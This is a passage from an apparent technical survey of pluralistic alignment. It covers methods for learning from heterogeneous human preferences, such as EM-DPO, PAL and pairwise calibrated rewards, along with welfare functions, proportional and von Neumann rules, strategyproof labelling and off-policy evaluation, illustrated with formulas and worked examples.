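Chidambaram and colleagues turned this into a training method, EM-DPO. Expectation-maximisation (EM) is a standard way to fit a model when group membership is unobserved: it alternates between estimating who belongs to which group and refitting each group's model. EM-DPO assumes that every annotator belongs to one of $K$ types, and it needs a log in which labels from the same annotator are linked. It works as follows:

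1. Make $K$ copies of the reference model, one per type, and give each type a share $\eta_k = 1/K$.
2. For each annotator $i$, compute how likely each copy makes that person's recorded choices. For a choice $y_w$ from a set of options $S$, copy $k$ gives the probability

$$P_k(y_w \mid S) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta \log \frac{\pi_k(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}\big)}{\sum_{y \in S} \exp\big(\beta \log \frac{\pi_k(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\big)}.$$

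3. Multiply these probabilities over all of the person's choices, multiply by $\eta_k$, and rescale so that the results add up to one over the types. This gives $\gamma_{ik}$, the probability that annotator $i$ belongs to type $k$.
4. Set each $\eta_k$ to the average of $\gamma_{ik}$ over annotators, and train each copy with DPO on the whole log, counting annotator $i$'s labels with weight $\gamma_{ik}$.
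5. Return to step 2. The experiments used five rounds.

With two options, $P_k$ is the probability inside the ordinary DPO loss. Evidence about a person's type builds up quickly. If two types are equally common, and one type's copy gives each of the person's choices a probability of 0.8 while the other's gives it 0.4, then after one label there is a 67% probability that the person belongs to the better-fitting type. After five labels, the probability is 97%.

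The researchers tested whether a third option helps, using simulated people with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each person made one choice between phrases that describe behaviour, such as "act wild and crazy". The table gives the share of test comparisons that the trained Mistral 7B models ranked correctly. For methods that train several models, it gives the result from the model that best suited each personality.

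| Training method | Personality 1 (30% of people) | Its opposite (30%) | Personality 3 (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the pooled labels | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO on pairs | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO on choices among three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| DPO with known personalities | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

The third option helped the two opposed personalities, whose labels nearly cancel in the pooled data, but ordinary DPO remained best for the largest group. The third option also fell well short of training with known personalities. Even when a log identifies the types in principle, an imperfect search on a finite log may not find them. EM is sensitive to its starting point, and the researchers' procedure for choosing $K$ gave four types here, although there were three.

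In a second test, 1,500 simulated people from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan each answered 32 opinion-poll questions, with answers drawn from their country's real results. EM-DPO was only slightly more accurate than ordinary DPO, averaging 73.5% over the four countries against 73.0%, but its margins between chosen and rejected answers were larger in every country.

Even a log that links each person's labels can't always distinguish a minority from a group of bad annotators. *RE-PO* (2025) uses the same alternating procedure but assumes that there is one true preference and that annotator $k$ reports it correctly with probability $\eta_k$. The chance of a recorded choice is then

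$$P(\text{choice is the true preference})\,\eta_k + P(\text{it is not})\,(1-\eta_k).$$

An annotator with $\eta_k = 0$ always reports the reverse of the true preference, so behaves exactly like a person with weights $-\theta$. On a log from two opposed groups, EM-DPO would find two types, while *RE-PO* would find one type and a set of people who are always wrong. For pairs, the two descriptions fit equally well unless the groups agree on some questions and differ on others.

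### From several types to one policy

EM-DPO produces one model per type, so a developer must know a user's type or combine the models. Chidambaram and colleagues combine them by minimising the largest regret. The regret of type $k$ is the utility it would get from its own best policy minus the utility it gets from the shared one:

$$R_k(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_k^*}\big[r_k(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_k(x,y)\big].$$

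In the running example, always giving A leaves group 1 with no regret and group 2 with a regret of 1, while always giving B leaves group 1 with a regret of 0.1 and group 2 with none. Without a KL penalty, the policy that minimizes the larger regret gives A about 9% of the time, which leaves both groups with a regret of about 0.09. Adding a constant to group 2's utilities doesn't change this policy, because regret is a difference between utilities. Multiplying them by ten does change it, so the method still works only if utilities are on a common scale. Minimizing the largest regret also makes the choice between two responses depend on which others are available, since a new response can raise the utility a group would get from its best policy.

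The algorithm starts by weighting all types equally. It runs DPO for a few batches, weighting each annotator's labels by the annotator's probable type and that type's current weight. Then it estimates each type's regret, using the log-ratio $\beta \log(\pi_k^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the utility of type $k$, and raises the weights of the types with the most regret. On the opinion-poll data, the largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO. On the personality data, it was 3.44, compared with 4.14.

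These regrets cover only the types that EM-DPO found. If it merges a small group into a larger one, the small group's own regret is not calculated, so the guarantee for the worst-off type does not cover the people who need it most.

### People as blends of prototypes

Few people fit one type exactly. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, instead describe each person as a blend of $K$ prototypes. They use the ideal-point model from psychology, in which people prefer whichever option lies closer to an ideal point in some space. For person $i$,

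$$P_i(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = h\big(\lVert f(x,y_2) - f(a_i)\rVert^2 - \lVert f(x,y_1) - f(a_i)\rVert^2\big), \qquad a_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\,p_k.$$

The function $f$ maps a prompt and response to a point, and $h$ turns the difference in squared distances into a probability, which is 1/2 when the difference is zero. The prototypes $p_k$ are the same for everyone, and each person's weights $w_{ik}$ are non-negative and sum to one.

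Suppose the space has one dimension, formality, with prototypes at 0 and 10. A person with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 has an ideal point of 3 and prefers a response at 2 to one at 6, because the squared distances are 1 and 9. A person with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 has an ideal point of 8 and prefers the response at 6, because the squared distances are 36 and 4.

Training starts from random prototypes and weights. For each batch of comparisons, the method computes the annotators' ideal points, measures their distances to the two responses, and adjusts $f$, the prototypes and the weights to make the recorded choices more probable. To add a new user, it keeps $f$ and the prototypes fixed and learns only that person's weights. With two prototypes, those weights reduce to a single number, which the method can estimate from a few labels. A user with no labels can start from the average of the existing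 users' weights.

Like EM-DPO, PAL needs labels grouped by annotator. Chen and colleagues tested it on comparisons of text summaries and generated images, and on a partly synthetic dataset with built-in differences between personas. PAL trains small networks on an existing model's features, and these were about as accurate as reward models made by fine-tuning a large model. The researchers also concluded that current preference datasets are a poor test of pluralism, because rigid instructions to annotators remove much of the disagreement that PAL is meant to learn.

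PAL assumes that a person's blend of prototypes stays the same across subjects. In a second version, the prototypes change with the prompt, so an ideal answer to a legal question can be more formal than an ideal joke, but each person's weights stay fixed. Someone who sides with one prototype on religion and another on medicine would be modeled as an average of the two on both subjects.

### Response times

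A log that records how long people took to choose can also show how strongly they prefer one response. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of decisions in psychology. In this model, a person accumulates noisy evidence about two options, choosing the first if the total reaches $+b$ and the second if it reaches $-b$. The evidence drifts at a rate $v$, the difference in the person's utility between the options, so strong preferences tend to produce quick choices. The probability of choosing the first option is $\sigma(2bv)$, so without the response times the model reduces to Bradley–Terry again.

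Echenique and colleagues derived a function $g_b(t)$ of the response time $t$ that makes the estimate

$$\hat{v} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\, g_b(t_i), \qquad z_i = \pm 1,$$

correct on average for any mixture of people. It gives a large weight to very quick choices and almost none to slow ones. The threshold $b$ is unknown, but the pattern of the fastest responses reveals it. No annotator identities are necessary, and one choice per person is enough.

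Suppose that people in the running example decide in this way, with a threshold so high that they rarely err. A still wins nearly 60% of the time, but group 1 chooses slowly and group 2 quickly. With enough labels, the estimate converges on the true average gap of 0.34 in B's favour. The impossibility result of Shirali and colleagues still holds, because it concerns anonymous choices without response times. However, the method recovers the population's average preference but not the groups, so a developer would learn that B has the higher average utility but not that 60% of people prefer A.

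On synthetic data, the error of an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit stopped falling as the data grew, while the new estimate's error kept shrinking. The researchers also tested both methods on 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. They fitted each person separately, averaged the results, and measured how closely estimates from anonymous samples matched the direction of that average. With 5,000 choices, the cosine similarity was about 0.998 for the new method and between 0.993 and 0.994 for the ordinary fit. The improvement was consistent but small, partly because the ordinary fit was already close.

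Nobody has yet shown that this method works for judgements of text, where much of the response time is reading time. Even a constant delay for reading makes the simple estimate of $b$ grow without limit. Echenique and colleagues have a correction for a constant delay, but not for one that varies unpredictably between people. They suggest treating response length as an additional feature. If some people are more cautious than others, and so have different thresholds, the method recovers the lowest threshold and applies it to everybody. A careful person with strong views can then look like someone who barely cares. Standard preference logs for language models do not record response times, so the method cannot be used on most existing logs, although response times would be easy to collect.

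### Shared directions without identities

*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, P3L, that uses an anonymous log to learn the main ways in which people differ and then finds out where a new user stands. The idea comes from work on reward models for text, but the paper applies it to simulated robots and vehicles, where people compare two recorded behaviours.

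P3L first trains a network to represent each behaviour as a vector, without using the preference labels. For every comparison, it subtracts the rejected behaviour's vector from the preferred one's. It then reduces these differences to a few shared directions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. Each direction can count as good or bad. A new user labels some comparisons, and P3L gives more weight to the directions that predict those labels well. The weighted sum is that user's reward function, which the researchers use to train a policy.

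The labels in the log contribute less to this than the description suggests. Reversing a label turns a difference $d$ into $-d$. The analysis depends on the covariance

$$\mathbb{E}[dd^{\top}] - \mathbb{E}[d]\,\mathbb{E}[d]^{\top},$$

and $dd^{\top}$ is the same for $d$ and $-d$. The labels therefore affect the directions only through the average difference $\mathbb{E}[d]$, which reflects the pooled preference. If two equal groups want opposite things and the average is zero, the directions describe how the recorded behaviours vary and nothing about who wanted what. Information about individuals comes from the new user's own labels. This is what the identification results would lead one to expect, and P3L can still work well if people happen to disagree about the things that vary most.

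In a task where an arm reaches for one of four goals, P3L predicted 93.5% of new users' held-out choices without annotator identities, compared with 54.7% for a single reward model. In a simulated kitchen with four possible tasks, it predicted 72.2%, compared with 78.4% for a version given the annotators' identities. But predicting most of a person's choices was not enough to produce the behaviour they wanted. The kitchen robot completed the user's preferred task 4.6% of the time when trained on rewards learned without identities, and 66.1% when trained on rewards learned with them. With only two possible tasks, the figures were 33% and 83%.

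The simulated users were also unusually simple, since each cared about only one objective. Text responses can vary in many ways that nobody cares about, so the largest directions of variation might be length or format, while people disagree about something that varies much less. P3L would then need more directions, and more labels from each new user to choose among them.

### Matching the shares without finding the groups

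Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, accept that an anonymous log cannot identify the true groups and aim for something it can support. They train a small set of reward functions $r_1, \dots, r_k$ with weights $a_1, \dots, a_k$ that add up to one. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the functions that prefer $y_1$ equals the share of people who prefer it. The average squared error

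$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,y_1) > r_j(x,y_2)\big] - P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)\Big)^2\Big]$$

measures how far a set falls short. Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise.

In the running example, a function that prefers A, with a weight of 0.6, and a function that prefers B, with a weight of 0.4, together have an error of zero. Any single reward function that prefers A has an error of $(1-0.6)^2 = 0.16$. The functions need not correspond to actual groups of people. A developer can train one policy per function, then show users several answers, let them choose a policy, or pick a policy at random according to the weights.

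Halpern and colleagues proved that a calibration error of $\varepsilon$ can be achieved with a number of reward functions at most proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, regardless of how many annotators there are. Unless P = NP, finding a perfectly calibrated set is intractable in the worst case, even for one prompt with all the shares known. They therefore add reward models one at a time, training each on the error that the current set leaves. The resulting sets had lower calibration error than the best possible single reward function, and their members differed from one another. A single function is easy to beat on contested pairs, though, because it must put the share at either 0 or 1.

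They also proved that a developer can remove functions whose preferences are far from everyone's without ruining the calibration, but the guarantee is loose. Suppose the error is 0.0001, and the developer removes every function that disagrees with people more than about five times as often as the best single function does. The bound then allows a typical error of up to 26 percentage points on a pair, although the actual loss may be much smaller.

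The method does not need annotators' identities, but measuring its success requires several labels per pair. If $n$ random annotators judge a pair that people split 60/40, chance adds $0.24/n$ to the measured squared error. With ten labels, as on part of Community Alignment, this is 0.024. With one label, as in HH and PRISM, it is 0.24, which is larger than the 0.16 difference in error between the calibrated set and a single function that prefers A. The added error is the same for every candidate, so a large log with one label per pair can still show which set is better, but not how good it is.

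Pairwise calibration also assumes that the recorded shares reflect real differences of opinion. If the 40% who chose B were undecided or mistaken, a calibrated set of reward functions will still reproduce their choices as if they expressed a point of view. The shares for each pair also don't show which opinions the same people hold. When two questions each split people 60/40, the two minorities might be the same people or have no members in common, and the log would look the same. A reward function in the set can therefore combine opinions that no one holds together.

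## What should a model be optimised for when people disagree?

Even if a developer knew which group everyone in the running example belonged to and how much they valued each response, the developer would still have to decide how often the model should give A. Maximising average utility is only one option, and the answer could be anything from never to always, depending on which defensible rule the developer chose.

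### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a roadmap for research on pluralistic alignment, define three ways in which a model can reflect disagreement:

- An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that the public finds acceptable. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it.
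- A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from a particular perspective when a user or developer specifies one.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

In the running example, an Overton-pluralistic model would present both A and B, a steerable one would give A to group 1 and B to group 2, and a distributional one would give everyone A 60% of the time.

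Each kind has a different weakness. A badly drawn Overton window creates false balance between strong and weak positions. POPE adds a diversity term to utility, but this does not guarantee that people support the extra answers. A steerable model can reduce a group to a stereotype. A distributional model repeats harmful opinions if they are common, and it is unclear which population a general-purpose chatbot should match.

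Ordinary alignment training seems to make the distribution of a model's answers less like that of people's answers. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to survey questions with those of US respondents, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions. For Llama-2-13B, the distance rose from 0.37 before alignment training to 0.53 after.

In their October 2026 review, Wu and Bodhwani keep these three categories but argue that anyone claiming pluralism must also state "whose preferences define success". These could be the preferences of a whole population, a country or a subgroup. Of the 70 works they collected, some from neighbouring fields, 29 specified both a kind of pluralism and whose preferences counted. Even when both are specified, a model can match the group's answers closely overall and still leave one out. If 70% of people choose answer A, 20%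 choose B and 10% choose C, a model that gives A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time misplaces only a tenth of the probability, but it never gives C.

### Welfare functions

When everyone must share one policy, a welfare function can combine the groups' interests into a single number. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, call each person or group with lasting preferences a party. If $V_m(\pi)$ is the average utility that party $m$ gets from policy $\pi$, and there are $M$ parties, the three standard welfare functions are

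$$W_{\text{util}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} V_m(\pi), \qquad W_{\text{Nash}} = \Big(\prod_{m=1}^{M} V_m(\pi)\Big)^{1/M}, \qquad W_{\text{egal}} = \min_m V_m(\pi).$$

Utilitarian welfare is the average of the parties' utilities, so a gain counts equally whoever receives it. Egalitarian welfare counts only the worst-off party's utility. Nash welfare lies between the two because it multiplies the utilities, so a given gain raises it more when it goes to a party that has little.

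Zhong and colleagues show how the objectives differ using an example with two equal parties and three responses. The first party values the responses at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the second values them at 0, 0.5 and 1. Every pairwise comparison in the pooled log splits 50/50, so a single fitted utility cannot identify the middle response as a compromise. Average utility can't either, since it is 0.5 for all three. Nash and egalitarian welfare both pick the middle response, because each of the others gives one party a utility of 0. This assumes that the model must always give the same response. If it can randomise, tossing a coin between the other two responses gives both parties the same expected utility as the compromise.

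In the running example, let $p$ be the probability of A. Group 1 gets $0.9 + 0.1p$ on average, and group 2 gets $1 - p$. Raising $p$ helps group 1 slightly and hurts group 2 ten times as much, so utilitarian and Nash welfare are both highest at $p = 0$, whether the groups are weighted equally or by size. Egalitarian welfare is highest at $p = 1/11$, where the two groups do equally well. The table also includes two rules that use only people's choices. One gives each response as often as people in the population choose it, and the other always gives the majority's response.

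| Objective | Probability of A | Utility for group 1 | Utility for group 2 | Average over people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian or Nash welfare | 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Egalitarian welfare | 1/11 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Proportionality | 0.6 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| Majority rule | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

A developer who has only the log could compute the last two rows but not the first two, because the welfare functions require utilities. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this is a particular problem for egalitarian aims. Those aims would treat a polarised population very differently from an indifferent one, but a developer cannot tell the two apart from one comparison per person.

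### Optimising welfare from an offline log

Zhong and colleagues show how to estimate welfare when the log records which party gave each label. Their method finds one policy for everyone, without collecting new responses:

1. Assume that each party follows a Bradley–Terry model, with a utility that is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and response. Fit all the parties together, on the assumption that a few combinations of features, the same for everyone, explain what they care about.
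2. For each party, keep every set of weights that fits the labels nearly as well as the best one.
3. Score each candidate policy by its welfare under the least favourable weights that remain.
4. Choose the policy with the highest score.

The cautious score makes the method less likely to choose a response that looks good only because the log has little data on it. Suppose the estimated welfare is 0.90 ± 0.05 for a common response and 1.00 ± 0.40 for a rare one. The method picks the common response because its lowest plausible value is 0.85, compared with 0.60 for the rare one. The same procedure works for all three welfare functions, since only the formula in step 3 changes.

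With probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen policy falls short of the best achievable welfare by at most a constant times

$$C\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(h^2 + \frac{d\,h^2\log d}{M} + \log\frac{M}{\delta}\right)}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of comparisons per party, $d$ is the number of features and $h$ is the number of shared combinations. Halving the shortfall takes four times as many comparisons. Adding parties reduces the middle term because they all help identify the shared combinations. The factor $C$ measures how poorly the log covers the kinds of response the best policy would give. If some party never judged anything similar, $C$ is very large and the bound is useless.

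The guarantee also requires honest labels, parties diverse enough to reveal every shared combination, and logged pairs that differ in every feature. It compares the result only with policies that always give the same response to the same prompt, so it does not cover comparisons with the egalitarian mixture in the table, with A at 1/11. The party labels are probably the hardest requirement to meet, since many logs lack them. The methods that infer groups from linked labels could supply them, but the guarantee does not account for mistakes in that inference.

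In a simulation with 24 parties, three prompts and nine possible responses, Zhong and colleagues found that models fitted to the pooled labels had a substantial welfare gap no matter how much data they used. Models fitted to each party separately improved with more data, but fitting the parties jointly worked better at every sample size. The simulation was designed to satisfy the assumptions and did not involve a language model.

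### Matching the population's shares

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, avoid utilities and party labels altogether. They want the model to give each response roughly as often as people rank it first, and they set out four axioms, or formal requirements, for a rule that turns preferences into a policy:

- Monotonicity: if a response rises in someone's ranking, its probability must not fall.
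- Pareto efficiency: if everyone prefers one response to another, the policy must favour it too.
- Population-proportional alignment: if a share $w(y)$ of people rank $y$ first, then $\pi(y) \ge \alpha\, w(y)$ for some positive $\alpha$, which may depend on the population. Perfect proportionality is $\alpha = 1$.
- Population-bounded manipulability: a group that misreports its preferences can push its favourite only up to a limit that depends on the group's size.

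Picking a random person and giving their favourite response would satisfy all four, but pairwise comparisons do not reveal how many people rank each response first. They do provide an upper limit. Anyone who ranks $y$ first also prefers it in every comparison, so the share of such people cannot exceed the response's lowest win rate:

$$w(y) \le u(y) = \min_{y' \neq y} P(y \succ y').$$

Kim and colleagues therefore make each response's probability proportional to this limit, $\pi(y) = u(y)/\sum_{y'} u(y')$. With two responses, the limits are exact, and the rule gives A 60% of the time in the running example. With more responses, every group gets at least $1/\sum_{y'} u(y')$ of its share, a fraction the developer can calculate from the log.

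In the compromise example above, the rule gives each party only two thirds of its share. Half the people rank the first response first and half rank the third first, so each of those responses should get a probability of one half. But all three responses have a lowest win rate of 50%, so the rule gives each a probability of one third, including the middle one, which nobody ranks first. Kim and colleagues proved that with $K$ responses, no method based on pairwise comparisons can guarantee every population more than $2/K$ of proportionality, which is two thirds when there are three responses.

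Paraphrases are a more practical problem. Halpern and colleagues note that a language model often produces many near-duplicate answers. Suppose the running example contained ten wordings of A, and people had no systematic preference among them. Each wording would win 50% of comparisons against the others, so its limit would be 0.5, compared with 0.4 for B. B's probability would fall from 40% to about 7%, even though nobody's opinion had changed. A developer who uses this rule on text needs to group equivalent responses first.

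Proportionality also conflicts with majority rule. If one response beats every other in pairwise votes, majority rule always picks it, so people who prefer something else get nothing. Kim and colleagues add a parameter that moves the policy gradually from one rule to the other. They tested it on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. At the proportional end, every group got at least 49% of its share, but people preferred the policy's choices to a random film only 60% of the time. The majority end raised that figure to 78% but left some groups with nothing. In a synthetic test on Qwen2.5-3B, with questions about favourite colours, the proportional version guaranteed every group only 9% of its share, which is weak but more than the essentially 0% under DPO. The proportional version's responses beat the original model's 62% of the time, compared with 86% for DPO's.

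### When majorities go in circles

Majority rule needs a response that beats all the others, and there may not be one. Suppose three groups rank three responses as follows:

| Group | Share of people | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | A, B, C |
| 2 | 35% | B, C, A |
| 3 | 25% | C, A, B |

Suppose each person ranks three responses consistently, but the majority's preferences form a cycle: A beats B with 65% of the vote, B beats C with 75%, and C beats A with 60%. No single utility function can reproduce this cycle, because it would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A.

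The von Neumann winner, also called a maximal lottery, is a mixture of responses that no other mixture beats on average. Let $M(y,y') = P(y \succ y') - P(y' \succ y)$ be the margin by which people prefer $y$ to $y'$. The mixture $p$ is a von Neumann winner if

$$\sum_{y,\,y'} p(y)\,q(y')\,M(y,y') \ge 0 \quad \text{for every mixture } q.$$

Such a mixture always exists. It is the best strategy in a two-player game where each player submits a response and a random person picks the one they prefer. Since the game is the same for both players, each can guarantee at least an even result. In a three-way cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The margins here are 0.3 for A over B, 0.5 for B over C, and 0.2 for C over A.

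| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who rank it first | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Borda count | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Probability under the von Neumann winner | 50% | 20% | 30% |

We can check the mixture against each response. Against B, for example, it gains $0.5 \times 0.3$ from A and loses $0.3 \times 0.5$ from C, which cancel out. A reward model fitted to equally common pairs would rank B first, since B has the highest Borda count, yet the von Neumann winner gives B least often. The von Neumann winner isn't proportional either, whereas the rule of Kim and colleagues gives 40%, 35% and 25% here, because those happen to be the three lowest win rates.

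If one response beats all the others, the von Neumann winner always gives it, so in the running example it always gives A. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) trains a language model towards this solution by having it compete against versions of itself. Gölz and colleagues proved that NLHF achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee from one label per person. With many responses, this distortion is about 1.08 at $\kappa = 1$ and 2.5 at $\kappa = 5$, the square roots of the bounds for RLHF without a KL penalty. When nothing else is known, the majority's choice is therefore a reasonable guess at the response with the highest average utility, but the guess can still be bad, as it is in the running example.

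Zhong and colleagues also give an offline version. They average the parties' margins for each pair of responses, subtract an allowance for uncertainty that is larger for pairs with few labels, and solve the game with the reduced margins. The method needs no utilities, but it requires a fixed list of responses, which must be short because the error bound grows with its length. The log must also include comparisons between the winning responses and every other response.

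### Offering several responses

The trade-offs so far arise because everyone receives one response. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, propose generating $k$ responses and letting the user choose. They measure success by how often a user finds at least one of the $k$ responses as good as a single response from any rival model. The best guarantee that holds for every population is

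$$\frac{k}{k+1}.$$

This is 50% for one response, 80% for four and 90% for nine. The proof uses a game with $k+1$ players, each of whom submits one response and wins if the user prefers it to all the others. This game has an equilibrium in which everyone samples from the same policy, so by symmetry each player wins at most $1/(k+1)$ of the time. No player can gain by switching policies, so any rival policy also beats the other $k$ responses at most $1/(k+1)$ of the time.

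A model trained by NLHF may not offer this benefit, because it may give the same majority response every time. In the running example, ten copies of A are no better for group 2 than one. The two-response policy of Cai and Zheng would sample A about 55% of the time. A pair of samples would then include group 1's favourite 80% of the time and group 2's favourite 70% of the time, so 76% of people would get their favourite, compared with 60% under majority rule. A model that always wrote one A and one B would satisfy everyone, but training a model to write whole sets is harder, because the number of possible sets grows exponentially with $k$.

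Cai and Zheng have not tested the method on a language model, and when the model gives more than one response, they have no general guarantee that training converges quickly to a single suitable policy. The method also assumes that users, or software acting for them, will read all the responses and choose well, so it suits a request for a poem better than a question where the user cannot tell which answer is right.

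### Comparing utilities across people

The welfare functions need everyone's utilities on a common scale, which people's choices cannot establish. In the running example, multiplying group 1's utilities by ten, or adding 10 to group 2's, would leave the log unchanged but alter what some of the rules recommend:

| Probability of A | Original utilities | Group 1's multiplied by 10 | Group 2's increased by 10 |
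|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian welfare | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Nash welfare | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Egalitarian welfare | 1/11 | 0 | 1 |
| Proportionality | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Majority rule | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Nash welfare is a partial answer, because multiplying one party's utilities by a constant multiplies the welfare of every policy by the same factor and leaves their ranking unchanged. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026), which studies how efficient the outcomes of games are, uses this property. Rescaling one player's utility changes the utilitarian measure of efficiency but not the Nash one. But Nash welfare needs a meaningful zero. Zhong and colleagues add a fixed constant to every utility to keep them all positive, and they acknowledge that different constants can lead to different policies. For example, if two parties value one response at 6 and 1, and another at 3 each,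 the second has higher Nash welfare, since $3 \times 3$ is more than $6 \times 1$. After adding 4 to every value, the first has higher Nash welfare, since $10 \times 5$ is more than $7 \times 7$.

Another reply is to rescale everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1. This gives each person an equal stake but removes the differences in intensity that utilities were supposed to capture. With only two responses, each person's preferred response gets 1 and the other gets 0, so maximising utilitarian welfare is the same as majority rule. Proportionality and majority rule don't need a common scale because they ignore intensity altogether. None of these replies provides a way to choose the scale from data, so a developer who reports a welfare figure should also report the scale used.

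### Who counts as a group

When a welfare function weights parties equally, its result depends on how the developer divides people into parties. Wu and Bodhwani note that splitting one perspective into two can increase its influence even though nobody has changed their mind. Weighting parties by population solves this for averages. Egalitarian welfare does not change when a party splits into identical halves, but a newly identified group with unusual preferences can become the worst off and determine the whole policy.

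Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) reply in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that a developer need not choose one set of groups. Their method takes a list of groups that may overlap, such as age bands and regions, and learns a policy that depends on which groups a user belongs to. It keeps a separate mixture of responses for each group, combines the mixtures for that user's groups, and updates them from the user's single comparison. With enough data, every group on the list gets the same distortion guarantee that NLHF gives the whole population, and a group whose members share a favourite response does almost as well as possible.

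The amount of data needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but a group one tenth the size needs ten times as many comparisons. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had a distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under NLHF. However, the method works on a fixed set of responses to one prompt and requires data on each user's groups both in training and in use. People whose group is not on the list of groups get no separate guarantee.

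### Harmful preferences and strategic labels

Taking disagreement seriously can mean serving preferences that a developer should refuse. Under proportionality, a model gives a harmful answer in proportion to how many people rank it first, and egalitarian welfare can give that answer weight because one group would be badly off without it. Sorensen and colleagues suggest limiting the options first, by excluding unreasonable answers or refusing to steer a model towards hateful perspectives. Zhong and colleagues likewise assume that which preferences are admissible is decided outside their method. This is workable, and developers already restrict what their models will say. But it moves part of the disagreement to an earlier stage, where someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and none of the rules above covers that decision.

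People may also label dishonestly once they know how a developer will use their labels. For example, someone who only slightly prefers A can exaggerate by never choosing B. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) showed that labellers can manipulate both the cautious welfare method of Zhong and colleagues and MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the utility of the worst-off group. In the paper's worst case, a single labeller reduces average utility to almost nothing by reporting a strong preference about a feature nobody cares about.

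A method is strategyproof if it gives nobody a reason to lie. By a classic theorem on voting, a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, with ten labellers, a strategyproof method may achieve only a tenth of the best possible average utility.

Their compromise is to estimate each labeller's feature weights separately and take the median for each feature, again with a cautious allowance for error. A labeller who exaggerates a weight that is already above the median does not change the median. The remaining incentive to lie shrinks as each person labels more pairs, if those pairs are varied enough and the policy can adjust each feature independently. The second condition is doubtful for text, because more detailed answers are usually longer.

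Proportional rules limit what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences, rather than removing the incentive to do so. Under Kim and colleagues' rule, a group with 40% of the population can never raise the probability of its favourite response above 70%, and in the running example group 2 gains nothing by lying. In the film experiment, misreporting by one group raised the probability of its favourite by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 points under NLHF, and less than 0.1 points under a version of Kim and colleagues' rule partway towards majority rule.

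## How can an old log score a new model?

Whatever objective a developer chooses, the obvious way to check a new model against it is to have people judge the model's responses. Off-policy evaluation tries to get the same answer from people's judgements of an older model. It estimates the target policy's value,

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big],$$

where $r(x,y)$ now stands for the average feedback people would give a response, such as the share who approve of it.

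Suppose people in the running example see one response at a time and approve of it with a probability equal to their utility. Then 60% of people approve of A and 94% approve of B. The old model mostly showed A, and the new one would mostly show B:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Records in the log | 800 | 200 |
| Approvals | 480 | 188 |
| Old model's probability | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| New model's probability | 0.2 | 0.8 |

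The raw approval rate in the log is 668 out of 1,000, or 0.668, which is the old model's value. The new model's value is $0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.94 = 0.872$. This calculation is easy because there are only two responses, each with hundreds of labels. In a real log, hardly any response appears twice, so a developer needs a method that doesn't require an approval rate for every response.

### The direct method

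The direct method fits a model $\hat r(x,y)$ that predicts the feedback, and averages its predictions over the new model's responses:

$$\hat V_{\text{DM}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{y}\pi(y \mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,y).$$

A developer can't sum over every possible text, but can sample responses from the new model and average the predictions for them. Off-policy evaluation developed in fields such as medicine, where trying a new policy can be dangerous. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) points out that language models are different, because generating text is cheap and only the labels are expensive. The predictor can itself be a language model, as in *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026), which uses language models as judges.

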